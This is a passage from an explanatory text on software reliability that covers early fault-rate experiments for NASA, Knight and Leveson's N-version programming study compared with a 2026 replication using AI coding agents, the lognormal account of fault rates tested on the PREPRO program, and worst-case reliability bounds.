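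Another fault in A3 passed an impossible value to a trigonometric function. In the 1982 study its rate was 0.010, the fourth highest in the program, and at that rate it would have appeared in most of the 50 new runs. It didn't appear in any of them, a total of about 6,400 executions, so its rate under the new profile was probably at least 20 times lower.

The failure rate of the whole program was more stable than the rates of its faults:

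| Faults fixed in B3 | Original profile | More inputs near the equator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.0093 |
| 3 | 0.0047 | 0.0048 |
| 4 | 0.0024 | 0.0030 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0022 |

The large difference after one fix comes from the fault with the uninitialised variables, which was usually the next to appear. Once that fault was removed, the two profiles gave similar failure rates. The distribution of fault rates can therefore stay skewed when the users change, even though the order of the faults within it changes. A maker who ranks faults by their rates at one customer's site may have the wrong order for another. Nagel and colleagues also tested the hypothesis that more uniform inputs would make the log-linear pattern straighter, and found little support for it.

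### The replications

Researchers seldom repeat experiments in software engineering, as *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* points out, but NASA paid for this one to be repeated at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina. There, Janet Dunham and John Pierce tested three programs for a radar-tracking problem, as they reported in *An experiment in software reliability* (1986). Nagel and Skrivan had used the same problem, and students wrote programs for it in 1986, as did AI agents in 2026. Dunham and Pierce also found that individual faults had significantly different rates and that the programs' failure rates fell approximately log-linearly.

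They checked outputs differently, by running the three programs side by side on the same inputs, together with a fourth that a senior analyst had written and tested extensively. Any disagreement stopped the test until someone had found the faulty program. This method misses a failure only if all four programs give the same wrong answer.

Dunham and Lauterbach then automated the procedure. In the earlier work, a programmer had applied the fixes by hand in 25 runs, which was slow and error-prone. The new software recognised each failure, installed the stored fix and continued testing, for 100 runs of up to 10,000 inputs each. They chose 100 runs so that most estimates would be within 25% of the true rate, with about 98% confidence.

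The first program had 11 faults, with failure rates ranging from 0.92 to about 0.000001 per execution. The two studies found only one fault in the second program, in more than three million executions combined. The third program's failure rate fell from 0.81 to 0.000027 over seven rounds of corrections, a factor of about four per round.

Dunham and Lauterbach also tested whether the faults in a program could all have the same rate. If the rates were equal, the test statistic would average between 10 and 20. It was 6,975 for the first program and 7,782 for the third. Leaving out faults that had appeared in fewer than ten runs lowered the figures to 3,630 and 5,220, so the result doesn't depend on a few poorly measured rare faults.

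The third program also shows that the shape of the distribution can depend on what counts as one fault. Several of its faults have exactly the same measured rate, about 0.02 per execution. In several parts of the program, the programmer had mishandled inputs with very few data points, so the same inputs triggered all of these faults. Counting them as a single mistake would give a shorter list with a different spread of rates.

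Dunham and Lauterbach reused the three programs that Dunham and Pierce had tested, so the two studies are not independent. The new runs made the rates more precise but didn't add to the sample of programmers. Dunham (1986), in *Experiments in software reliability*, summarised four experiments from the same research and also described the sample of programs as small.

### Limits of the experiments

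All the programs were small. Nagel and colleagues picked problems that were hard enough to cause mistakes but would not take weeks to program. The Boeing studies used five programmers in all. One of them, C, was under personal stress that affected the work, so the researchers advised caution with C3. The most experienced programmers wrote the two assembler programs, so it is hard to separate the effect of the language from that of experience.

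Small programs may have too few faults to study. For *An Empirical Study of Flight Control Software Reliability* (1986), the same team at the Research Triangle Institute tested three versions of a module that controls an aircraft's pitch. They ran more than 14 million inputs, or about 78,000 hours of simulated flight, and found four faults, all in one version. Dunham and Pierce suggested that the example had been too simple.

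The steep fall in failure rates is also partly due to the programs' small size. When a program has 15 faults whose rates span five powers of ten, there are only a few faults at each level, so removing one makes a large difference. The 1,000-fault program built from Adams's data has many faults at each level, so even the early fixes each remove only about 2% of the remaining failures. The value of b must therefore depend on the size of the program, and the figures from these experiments can't be assumed to hold for an operating system.

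The faults in these experiments caused failures much more often than the ones Adams measured. The programs had passed only a few fixed tests, so they still had faults that affected almost every input and that any serious testing would have removed before release. Even D3's rarest known faults would appear about once every three days in a program that ran once a second. Adams's rarest class would affect a user once in 5,000 years, which is some 600,000 times less often.

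Restarting the program cannot reveal a fault that never appears. The researchers saw three of D3's faults only once each in about 250,000 executions, so the true rate of each could plausibly be anywhere from a fortieth of the estimate to five times the estimate. They can still be used to estimate roughly the combined rate of the unseen faults. A fault with rate L is unseen after T executions with probability exp(−LT). If it stays in the program or returns with each restart, it has appeared exactly once with probability about LT exp(−LT). The expected combined rate of the unseen faults is therefore the expected number of faults seen exactly once, divided by T. For D3 this gives an estimate of 3/250,000, or 0.000012 per execution. That equals the estimated combined rate of the three rarest known faults, and it could come from three more faults like them or from thousands that are each far rarer.

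## One specification programmed by students in the 1980s and by AI agents in 2026

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program independently, all from the same specification. In 1984 Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs. The problem was one that the researchers at Boeing and the Research Triangle Institute also used, though they tested only a few programs and repeated the testing of each many times. In 2026 Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus gave the students' specification to AI coding agents, which are language models with software that lets them write, edit and run code.

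Both experiments tested *N-version programming*, in which several versions of a program run side by side and the system uses the majority's output. The method helps most if the versions fail independently. To check whether they do, the researchers counted each version's failures, and these counts also show how unevenly the failures are distributed across the versions.

### The Launch Interceptor problem

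The program is part of an imaginary anti-missile system. It receives between 2 and 100 points from a radar and decides whether to launch an interceptor, in three steps:

1. Check 15 conditions. One of them holds if some three consecutive points cannot all fit inside a circle of a given radius.
2. Combine the conditions in pairs, using AND, OR or neither as a second input prescribes, to fill a table of 15 rows and 15 columns.
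3. Launch only if every entry is true in each row that a third input marks as relevant.

Knight and Leveson compared all 241 intermediate and final results from each student's program with those of a well-tested reference program. They counted a failure if any result differed or the student's program crashed, so a failure did not always mean a wrong launch decision.

Each student had 15 worked examples for debugging. A finished program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson drew a different set of 200 for each program, because using the same tests for all of them might have filtered out faults that the programs shared.

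The 2026 experiment used 23 pairings of an agent with a model, and each pairing wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of these 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening test of 200 cases.

| | Students, 1984 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
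| Worst version's share of all failures | 51% | 56% |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

The students' figure for independent failures comes from Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on Derek Jones's blog.

### The students' faults

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 21 versions that failed. They counted each version's faults separately, and counted two faults if a student made the same mistake in two similar conditions.

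Seven versions had only one fault each, so their failure counts measure the rates of those faults: 2, 4, 71, 115, 260, 264 and 554 failures per million inputs. The version that failed most often had three faults, and at least one of them must have caused more than 3,200 of its 9,656 failures. The rates therefore differed by a factor of at least 1,600, even among faults that had survived acceptance testing. The number of faults in a version was a poor guide to its reliability. The version with the most faults, seven, failed less than a tenth as often as the least reliable one.

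Some mistakes that looked likely to cause frequent failures caused few. One student typed the wrong array index in a function call, so the program used one point's coordinate in place of another's. This caused only 1,297 failures in a million inputs.

*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes a study with Paul Ammann of the inputs that trigger these faults. They took an input on which a version failed, varied two of its coordinates over a fine grid, and marked the points where the output was wrong. The marked points formed solid patches. A grid spacing of 0.2 was fine enough to show the patch for one fault, but another fault in the same version needed a spacing of 0.000001, and its patch had about one 40-billionth of the area. When they moved every radar point by 0.001 and ran the program again, the new input was almost always outside the small patch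 but almost never outside the large one. The patches are slices through spaces of 18 and 30 dimensions, so their areas don't convert directly into occurrence rates, but they show that two mistakes by one programmer can differ enormously in the range of inputs that trigger them.

### Mistakes that several versions share

About half of the students' faults involved two or more versions. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the experiment required a function that compares only six significant digits, so the answers differed in borderline cases. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures per version, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

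Another shared mistake concerned three points on a straight line. The angle at the second of the three in the input can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one version fail 231 times and another only 37 times, always on inputs where the first failed too. The same mistake can have a different occurrence rate in each program, depending on the code around it.

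Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the joint failures to two causes. Some students made equivalent logical errors, apparently because parts of the problem were harder than others. Other errors looked unrelated but caused failures on the same special inputs.

The share of common faults varies between experiments. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 distinct faults in 20 versions of another program, and fewer than 12% of those faults were correlated. Most of the common faults were trivial, and proper testing would easily have caught them.

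The AI agents' failures coincided much more exactly than the students' did. The published counts imply that 18 of the 21 versions that failed all failed on the same 419 inputs, and that 16 of those 18 failed on no others. These versions include programs in all three languages. Knight reports that among the students' programs, faults with identical failure behaviour were very rare and partial overlap was much more common.

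The 419 failures came from a geometrical mistake. Three of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. For two of these conditions, many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is the smallest only if the triangle has no angle above 90 degrees. For a long, flat triangle, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter and is much smaller than the one the agents computed. The error affects the output only when the given radius falls between the radii of these two circles and no other set of three points settles the condition anyway, which helps to explain why it caused so few failures.

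Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) cautions against treating these versions as copies. In another release of the data, 14 versions each failed on 421 inputs. Jones ran two of them on five new sets of a million inputs, and their failure counts differed by one or two in four of the sets. The two versions probably have slightly different faults that cause almost the same failures.

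The 18 versions' failures on those 419 inputs make up about 41% of all failures in the 2026 experiment, the worst version's other failures 54%, and everything else 5%. The remaining mistakes included measuring the distance to a line segment instead of to the whole line, and leaving out checks on when a condition applies. Versions written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro contained a mistake much like the students' cosine error. They compared an angle with a threshold where the reference program compared the angle's complement, and the limited-precision function gave different answers when the angle was very close to the threshold. The specification was ambiguous on this point, whereas Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults in their experiment came from a defect in the specification.

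Majority voting removed most of the failures that only one version had. Across all 17,296 groups of three AI versions, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. The circle mistake caused nearly all the remaining failures, a larger share than before voting, because two versions that make it outvote a correct one.

The pooled figures in the table understate how strongly the AI versions' failures coincided. If the versions failed independently, 115 joint failures would be expected, but about 85 of those would involve the worst version, simply because it failed so often. The Rust versions included no such outlier, and the researchers saw 419 joint failures among them, where five would be expected if they failed independently.

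### What the 200 tests remove

A fault that causes a failure on a fraction p of inputs has probability (1 − p)²⁰⁰ of causing no failure in 200 random tests. The main experiment then reveals it only if it causes a failure on at least one of the million inputs.

| Fault's rate per input | Passes the 200 tests | Appears in a million inputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.0000001% | 100% | under 0.0000001% |
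| 0.01 | 13% | 100% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 82% | 100% | 82% |
| 0.0001 | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 63% | 63% |
| 0.0000001 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

The experiments could therefore observe only faults with rates between about one in 100 and one in a million. The worst version in each experiment was near the upper limit and had only a 12–14% chance of passing the 200 tests on a given attempt.

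Nagel and Skrivan would have missed the faults that did most to skew the distribution if they had started counting only after the Boeing programs for a missile-tracking problem had passed such a screen. Program A1 would have needed two fixes to have a better than even chance of passing 200 tests, and E1 would have needed four. Those fixes removed more than 99% of each program's original failure rate.

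The screen also worked differently in the two experiments. According to Shape of Code, the agents could not repair a version that failed the screen, so rejecting it removed any rare faults along with the frequent ones. Of the 21 rejected attempts, 12 did not produce the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave wrong answers. Only four of the 52 programs that ran properly gave a wrong answer within 200 cases, so faults that affect a large share of inputs were apparently uncommon in the agents' finished code even before the screen.

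The 27 AI versions that never failed could still contain many faults with rates below one in a million. By the rule of three, a million inputs without a failure shows only that a version's failure rate is below about three per million, with 95% confidence. Knight and Leveson regarded each input as an unusual radar event. If such events occur every ten minutes, a million of them correspond to about 20 years of service, so a fault with a rate of one in a million has an MTTF of about 20 years. In Adams's table, 96% of the faults are rarer than that.

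### Changing the radar inputs

All these rates depend on how the experimenters generated the radar points. The 2026 experimenters drew the coordinates uniformly between −100 and 100. Jones found the 3.9-fold increase, reported in *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced*, by rerunning four of the AI-written programs with triangular distributions, in which values near a chosen peak are more likely.

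The new distributions placed the points closer together. As the average distance between two points fell from 104 to 93, the failure rate of three programs rose by a factor of 1.9. At a distance of 82 it was 3.6 times the original rate, and the largest increase came at 73. Chance does not explain the increase, because changing the random seed under the original distribution changed the number of failures by only about 10–20%. The fourth program, written in Python, failed less often under the new distributions. Whether closer points cause more failures or fewer depends on the mistake, as the Boeing researchers also saw when they moved their satellite inputs towards the equator.

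Jones's result makes it hard to compare the students with the agents. The students' programs failed 1.8 times as often on average as the agents' programs, but a change of input distribution alone can have a larger effect than that. The students' programs received coordinates between −40 and 40 from a distribution that was not uniform. Another reason for doubt, given in Shape of Code, is that later experiments with human programmers also found much lower failure rates than Knight and Leveson did, which suggests that their use of students raised the rates.

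Jones also tested whether a program fails with a constant probability on each input, in which case the gaps between failures should follow an exponential distribution. The gaps for a Rust version by Claude Haiku 4.5 came close to this distribution, but Shape of Code reports that they are better described as two groups, with about a tenth averaging 482 inputs and the rest averaging 2,735. A single failure rate is therefore a reasonable summary of this program, though some kinds of input are more likely to make it fail than others.

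### Skew in the agents' code

The AI-written programs do show a wide spread of failure rates. Two versions failed on only about ten inputs in a million, the circle mistake caused 419 failures, and the worst version had about 10,000 failures beyond those. These rates span a factor of about 1,000 within the limited part of the distribution that the experiment could observe. But most versions had no visible fault or just one, so the data provide little evidence about how rates are distributed within a single program. Much of the skew is between programs, and one version accounts for over half the failures. Without that version, the circle mistake would account for about 88% of the failures.

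Programs of a few hundred lines are also much smaller than the products Adams studied. Knight and Leveson noted that many faults in large systems arise in the connections between components, and a short program has few such connections.

These rates describe finished programs, not how often a model makes a mistake. Each configuration wrote its program once, so a version with the circle mistake could come from an agent that makes it every time or from one that makes it once in twenty attempts. Researchers would have to ask the same agent for the program many times to tell which. The experiment also did not test the models' conduct, such as whether they would deceive a user or help with a crime.

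## Why rates spread so widely: the lognormal account and its test on a space-agency program

Fault rates differ by factors of a thousand or more in IBM's mainframe products, in the small programs that Boeing tested for NASA, and in code by students and AI agents. *The lognormal distribution of software failure rates* (Mullen, 1998) offered a general explanation, which Bishop and Bloomfield summarised and extended. A fault usually causes a failure only when several conditions hold at once, as with the AI agents' circle mistake. The rate of such a fault is the probability of the first condition, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on.

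If a fault's rate is the product of many independent random factors, the logarithm of the rate is the sum of the factors' logarithms. By the central limit theorem, such a sum tends towards a bell curve, provided that no single term dominates. The rate itself then tends towards a *lognormal distribution*. The median of this distribution gives the typical rate, and sigma, the standard deviation of the rate's natural logarithm, gives the spread. If sigma is zero, every fault has the same rate, as in the Jelinski–Moranda model.

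### An example with ten branch points

Suppose each run of a program passes ten branch points, and each branch point sends 90% of runs one way and 10% the other, regardless of what happened before. The branches lead to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different blocks of code, and each run ends in one of them. The probability that a run ends in a particular block is 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of times the path to that block takes the 10% direction.

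| Rare turns on the way | Blocks | Chance that a run reaches a given block | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 35% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.039 | 39% |
| 2 | 45 | 0.0043 | 19% |
| 3 | 120 | 0.00048 | 5.7% |
| 4 | 210 | 0.000053 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0000059 | 0.15% |
| 6 to 10 | 386 | 0.00000066 or less | 0.015% |

Suppose every block contains one fault, which causes a failure each time the block runs. The 11 faults behind at most one rare turn make up 1.1% of the total and cause 74% of the failures. The 638 faults behind five or more rare turns make up 62% of the total and cause 0.16% of the failures. Failures are even more concentrated than in Adams's table, although all the branch points work the same way and all the faults are equally bad once a run reaches them.

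Each rare turn divides the rate by nine, so the logarithm of the rate falls in equal steps. The number of blocks at each step roughly follows a bell curve that peaks at five rare turns. Sigma is about 3.5. The rates spread out because the branches are uneven. If every branch point split the runs equally, each block would run once in 1,024 runs and all the faults would have the same rate.

### Bishop and Bloomfield's model

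Bishop and Bloomfield used this idea to model a program as a set of *basic blocks*, stretches of code with no branches inside them. They assumed that each fault sits in one block, is equally likely to be in any block, and has the same chance of causing a failure whenever its block runs. The fault's rate is then proportional to how often its block runs.

Real branch points do not all split 90 to 10, so they simulated a tree in which each branch probability was a random number between 0 and 1. With five branch points on the way to a block, the distribution of execution rates was still lopsided. With 15 or 20, it was wider and close to lognormal.

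The width follows from a short calculation. The natural logarithm of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of exactly 1, and the variances of independent quantities add up. After B branch points the variance is B, so

sigma = √B

Bishop and Bloomfield give 0.84√B because they multiplied by a constant from their simulation when they should have divided by it. If they had divided, their simulation would also have given a factor of 1.00. For ten branch points, sigma is 3.2, and the execution rates of the middle 90% of the blocks span a factor of about 29,000.

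In a tree, doubling the number of branch points adds only one level of depth, so sigma grows slowly with the size of the program. Sigma rises from 3.6 to 4.8 when the number of branch points increases from 10,000 to 10 million. Bishop and Bloomfield suggest this is why Adams found such similar distributions in different products.

A single tree is a poor model of most programs, however. Bishop and Bloomfield found that code often has a main path that splits into branches, which later rejoin. A program with n branch points in b separate sections has a depth of about log₂(n/b), and its sigma is the square root of that depth.

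### The test on PREPRO

To check the model, Bishop and Bloomfield used PREPRO, a C program of just over 10,000 lines that computes parameters for an antenna array. The European Space Agency had commissioned it, and earlier researchers had documented its faults. Switches in the source code put the faults back one at a time, so they could compare the output of a faulty version with that of the corrected one. A separate program generated random input files, and they changed the odds of each element in those files to create two usage profiles. The corrected version still crashed in about 1% of the tests for reasons they could not identify. They excluded those tests, so the measured rates leave out whatever caused the crashes.

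They first counted how often each block ran per test. The standard deviation of the logarithm of these rates was 2.5 under one profile and 2.4 under the other, even though individual blocks' rates changed by up to a factor of ten. The Boeing researchers had seen something similar when they changed their satellite inputs.

A lognormal curve matched the general shape of the execution rates but clearly misfitted the peak and the tails. The measured peak, at one execution per test, was higher than the curve's and offset from it, because a large share of the code was in the central thread that every run passes through. In the upper tail, some blocks ran between 10 and 100 times per test, which is impossible in a tree without loops. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that loops and subroutines only multiply the rate by further factors, so the result should still be close to lognormal.

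They summarised the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and reported the result as a 93% probability that the rates were lognormal. The 93% is instead the probability that a random sample from the fitted curve would show at least as large a gap as the real data did. The figure also overstates the fit somewhat, because the curve's mean and spread came from the same data.

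Bishop and Bloomfield next tested whether faults sit in blocks with typical execution rates. Code that seldom runs gets less testing, so it might keep more of its faults, but a reviewer reading the code can find mistakes there too. They compared the execution rates of the blocks containing 28 known faults with those of all the blocks that the inputs could reach, and found no significant difference. With only 28 faults, however, the two cumulative distributions could be about 25 percentage points apart before the test reached the usual 5% threshold. The list may also under-represent faults in rarely executed code, since frequent faults tend to be found first.

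The chance that a fault causes a failure when its block runs ranged from about 0.01 to 1, so the assumption that this chance is the same for every fault was wrong. Its distribution was much the same under both profiles, which suggests that the chance doesn't depend on how often the block runs. If so, it's one more independent factor in the product, and the rates should remain close to lognormal unless this factor dominates the others.

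The extra factor appears to widen the spread only slightly, raising sigma from 2.4 to 2.5. Its logarithm had a variance of 0.69. Bishop and Bloomfield compare this with a variance of 2.4 for the execution rates, but 2.4 is evidently the standard deviation, so the variance is about 5.8.

Finally, they multiplied the fitted lognormal curve by the measured distribution of failure probabilities and compared the result with the faults' actual failure rates. The two were close for rates between about 0.0001 and 1 per test, which supports the idea that a fault's rate is the product of two independent quantities. Both distributions came from measurements of PREPRO itself, so the result is not a prediction from the program's structure alone. The comparison also does not cover the very rare faults that make up most of Adams's table.

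PREPRO has about 600 branch points, and Bishop and Bloomfield thought it unlikely to have more than ten sections. For a program like this, the structural formula with the corrected constant gives a sigma between 2.4 and 3.0. The measured values, 2.4 and 2.5, are at the low end of that range.

### Sigma in operating systems

Mullen fitted lognormal distributions to failure data for two versions of the operating system from Stratus, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, and for five IBM products. Bishop and Bloomfield report that the fitted values of sigma were 3.28 and 2.68 for Stratus and 3.27, 3.51, 3.44, 2.56 and 3.50 for IBM.

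With a sigma of 3, a fault one standard deviation above the median has e³ = 20 times the median rate, or 1.3 orders of magnitude more. The middle 95% of faults span about five orders of magnitude. The next table gives the consequences for several values of sigma, if the rates are exactly lognormal:

| Sigma | Factor spanned by the middle 95% of faults | Share of failures from the most frequent 1% of faults | Share of failures from the rarer half |
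|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 50 | 9% | 16% |
| 2.56 | 23,000 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 130,000 | 75% | 0.1% |
| 3.51 | 950,000 | 88% | 0.02% |

At a sigma of 3, half of the expected failures come from faults whose rates are more than three standard deviations above the median, and only one fault in 740 is that frequent. A program with 1,000 faults has an average of 1.35 such faults and about a one in four chance of having none. Two programs with the same distribution can therefore have very different failure rates if one happens to contain one or two of these faults and the other doesn't. This may be why Adams's nine products had similar shares of rare faults but very different shares of frequent ones.

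The structural formula gives about the right sigma for an operating system, but it can't predict the value for a particular product. Bishop and Bloomfield suppose a million lines of code with a branch every ten lines, or 100,000 branch points. The corrected formula then gives a sigma of 4.1 if the code is a single tree, 3.2 if it is split into 100 sections and 2.6 if it is split into 1,000. Matching the measured range requires between 20 and 1,000 sections, and Bishop and Bloomfield did not have the structure of the real products to check this number.

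### Other distributions of rates

Adams instead used a power law, which Miller attributes to R. W. Phillips of IBM. Phillips noticed that the number of faults at each rate was proportional to an inverse power of the rate. The Boeing team's log-linear pattern suggested that the rates form a geometric sequence, and Siemens engineers found the same pattern in telecommunications projects. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates*, which describes the Siemens model, gives the ratio of each rate to the one before as between 0.92 and 0.96. At those ratios, the rate falls tenfold over 28 to 56 successive faults, whereas in the small Boeing programs two to five fixes were usually enough.

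Each form implies a different course for the program's failure rate when programmers fix on sight:

| Form | Rates of the faults | Program's failure rate after t units of use |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | All the same | Falls exponentially |
| Power law | Number of faults with a rate above L is proportional to L⁻ᶜ, with c between 0 and 1 | Proportional to 1/t¹⁻ᶜ |
| Geometric | Each rate is a fraction r of the one before | About 1/(t ln(1/r)) |
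| Lognormal | Logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve | Falls more slowly than 1/t at first and faster later |

Under the power law, each tenfold increase in use divides the failure rate by the same factor, which is about 3 if c is 0.5. Under the geometric form, the factor is 10. Under a lognormal with a sigma of 3, each factor is roughly 1.6 times the one before. In the program built from Adams's table, the failure rate is divided by 3.1 when combined use goes from 10 to 100 years, and by 5.2 when it goes from 100 to 1,000 years.

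The shares of faults in Adams's table bend in the same direction. Among the most frequent faults, each class has about 2.5 times as many faults as the next more frequent class, but among the rarest the factor drops to 1.2, whereas a pure power law would keep it constant. A lognormal with the same overall bend has a sigma of about 3.3, well within the range of Mullen's values. Mullen also found that a lognormal fits the IBM data better than the power law, and Bishop and Bloomfield report that a lognormal fitted the Stratus data well too.

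Over a short stretch of use, however, the forms are hard to tell apart, because a short piece of the lognormal curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic plot. To distinguish them, researchers need data that span several orders of magnitude of use, or direct estimates of the rates of many individual faults. Such estimates can come from rediscovery counts in the field or repeated runs in the laboratory. PREPRO offered another route, because researchers could measure the execution rate of every block, and it has far more blocks than known faults.

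Tests of predictions have not settled the question either. The Siemens engineers compared the geometric model with four established models on five sets of failure data. The geometric model performed consistently well, though others did better on particular projects. None of the four was lognormal, and one, a logarithmic model by Musa and Okumoto, was closely related to the geometric model. Miller had shown that it implies an approximately geometric pattern among the rare faults.

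All these forms are mixtures of exponentials, because the program's failure-rate curve is a sum of decaying exponentials, one for each fault. Such a curve must be *completely monotone*: it falls, the fall keeps slowing, the slowing itself fades, and so on through every higher derivative. Miller proved that nearly every curve with this property corresponds to some set of fault rates. The requirement excludes some curves that look reasonable, such as a failure rate of 1/(t² + 2t + 2). This curve falls smoothly towards zero, but its fourth derivative has the wrong sign when t is small, so no set of independent faults with fixed rates could produce it.

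### The rarest faults

Miller's mathematics implies that anyone who knew the failure-rate curve exactly could calculate every fault's rate. When the curve is estimated from observed failures, the rates of the rarest faults are nearly impossible to determine, because those faults have caused so few failures.

Suppose that after 100 years of combined use, some group of undiscovered faults still adds 0.01 failures a year. The group could be ten faults, each with a mean time to failure of 1,000 years, or 10,000 faults, each with a mean time to failure of a million years. Over the next 100 years, programmers would expect to discover 0.95 of the ten faults or 1.0 of the 10,000. No realistic failure record could distinguish the two cases, even though one has a thousand times as many faults. The difference matters in the long run, because after another 10,000 years of use the ten faults would almost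 certainly be gone, while the 10,000 would still cause 0.0099 failures a year.

Adams's table has the same problem, because it stops at an MTTF of 5,000 years. If the lognormal that roughly matches the bend in the table continued beyond that point, the median MTTF would be about 13,000 years, and over half of the faults would be rarer than those in the table's rarest class. A power law without a cut-off would add an unlimited number of even rarer faults. Customers would see nearly the same failures under either distribution, although the number of faults left in the program would differ enormously.

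*Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (Miller, 1991) includes a forecasting method that Miller and Ariela Sofer developed to avoid choosing a parametric form. They divide the record into equal periods, roughly estimate the failure rate in each, and then find the nearest completely monotone sequence of rates, imposing only as many of the monotonicity conditions as is practical. Many continuations of this sequence fit the past equally well, so the method gives the highest and lowest possible forecasts.

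For example, suppose the estimated rate has just fallen from 1.1 to 1.0 failures a week. If we assume only that the rate cannot rise and its fall cannot speed up, the expected number of failures over the next ten weeks is between 4.5 and 10. The lower figure applies if the rate keeps falling by 0.1 every week, and the upper if it stops falling. If the previous drop was 0.12, and each drop can be at most 0.02 smaller than the last, the upper limit comes down to 8.2. Assuming a lognormal or geometric form would give a single forecast, but part of its precision would come from the assumption.

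Small errors in sigma also cause large errors in the estimated rates of rare faults. An engineer who knows a program's initial failure rate and number of faults can calculate the median fault rate from sigma. Raising sigma from 3 to 3.3 lowers that median by a factor of 2.6.

### A bound for any distribution

Engineers can still limit the failure rate without knowing the distribution, as Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) showed in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, set out the derivation. When programmers fix on sight, a fault with rate L is expected to contribute L exp(−Lt) to the failure rate after t units of use. The derivative with respect to L is

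(1 − Lt) exp(−Lt)

This is zero when L = 1/t, and the contribution is then 1/(et), where e is 2.718. Any other rate gives a smaller contribution. A program that started with N faults therefore satisfies

expected failure rate after time t ≤ N/(et)

For 1,000 faults after 100 years of combined use, the bound is 1,000/(2.718 × 100), or 3.7 failures a year for one user. The program built from Adams's table has 1.0 a year at that point, so the bound is nearly four times too high. The bound is no help early on, because after ten years it is 37 failures a year, more than four times the program's starting rate.

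A program can reach the bound only if all its faults have a rate of exactly 1/t. If all 1,000 faults had a mean time to failure of 100 years, the expected failure rate after 100 years would equal the bound, about 3.7 a year. After 1,000 years it would be about 0.0005 a year, while the bound would be 0.37. When the rates are widely spread, only a fraction of the faults have rates near 1/t at any time.

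If the rates are lognormal, that fraction has a known limit. On a logarithmic scale, the bell curve is nowhere higher than 1/(√(2π) sigma), so at most N/(√(2π) sigma) faults lie within each unit of ln L. Replacing the curve by this maximum everywhere can only increase the result, and the sum then becomes the integral of exp(−Lt) over all rates L, which is 1/t. Hence

expected failure rate after time t ≤ N/(√(2π) × sigma × t)

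Bishop and Bloomfield derived this bound in 2003 using a more general inequality. With a sigma of 3, the constant in the denominator is 7.5 instead of 2.7, so 1,000 faults cause at most 1.3 failures a year after 100 years. Across Mullen's range of sigma, this limit is between 1.1 and 1.6 failures a year. The failure rate of a lognormal program with a sigma of 3 comes within about 10% of the bound at its closest. If sigma is below 1.08, the general bound is tighter.

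The lognormal bound is easy to misuse because it requires counting all the faults, including those that may never cause a failure. For the Adams-based program, with a sigma of 3, the bound is 0.13 failures a year after 1,000 years of use, but the program would have 0.20. The table leaves out faults rarer than its last class, so the program's 1,000 faults are only part of a lognormal distribution, and a larger share of them have MTTFs near 1,000 years than in the full distribution. The general bound of 0.37 still holds.

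The general bound's weak point is also the number of faults, N, which engineers usually estimate from the size of the program. If programmers eventually find more than N faults, the bound was wrong from the start. For a small safety system, N can be the expected number of dangerous faults, which may be less than one. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if there is a 90% probability that such a program has no dangerous fault, its chance of ever failing dangerously is at most 10%, however long it runs. That conclusion requires no testing, so its value depends entirely on the evidence for the 90%.

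Under the bound, even a program with a single possible fault could need up to 370 million hours of use, or 42,000 years, before its expected failure rate falls below one per billion hours.

### When the bounds fail

Both bounds limit an average. If a program started with 1,000 faults, all with the worst rate for 100 years of use, about 368 would remain after that time, give or take 15, and the program's failure rate would be close to the bound. If it started with only one such fault, the fault would have a 37% chance of remaining, and the failure rate would then be e times the bound for one fault. Otherwise the rate would be zero.

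The derivation also assumes that programmers notice every failure and remove its cause at once. If a fault causes d failures on average before someone fixes it, the bound becomes Nd/(et). With three failures per fix, the limit for the 1,000-fault program after 100 years rises from 3.7 to 11 failures a year. Repairs must also introduce no new faults, because a fault added in last month's update has had only a month of use in which to cause a failure, even if the rest of the program has been in use for a century.

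Adding up the faults' contributions is valid only if the faults do not interact, unlike Dunham and Lauterbach's pair, and the usage profile stays the same. A fault in code that nobody used during the first 100 years was certain to survive them, and the fault's rate may be much higher than 1/t once customers start using that code.

Even a fixed profile may not be enough if successive inputs are similar. Bishop's *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* gives experimental and theoretical evidence that the inputs that trigger a fault form connected regions, like the solid patches in the students' missile programs. A control system reads temperatures or positions that change gradually, so it may stay outside such a region for a long time and then fail on many readings in a row. A million readings taken a second apart may therefore reveal much less about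 the remaining faults than a million independent tests, and t in the formulas has to be smaller than the running time suggests.

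## Crash reports from millions of computers: Windows Error Reporting

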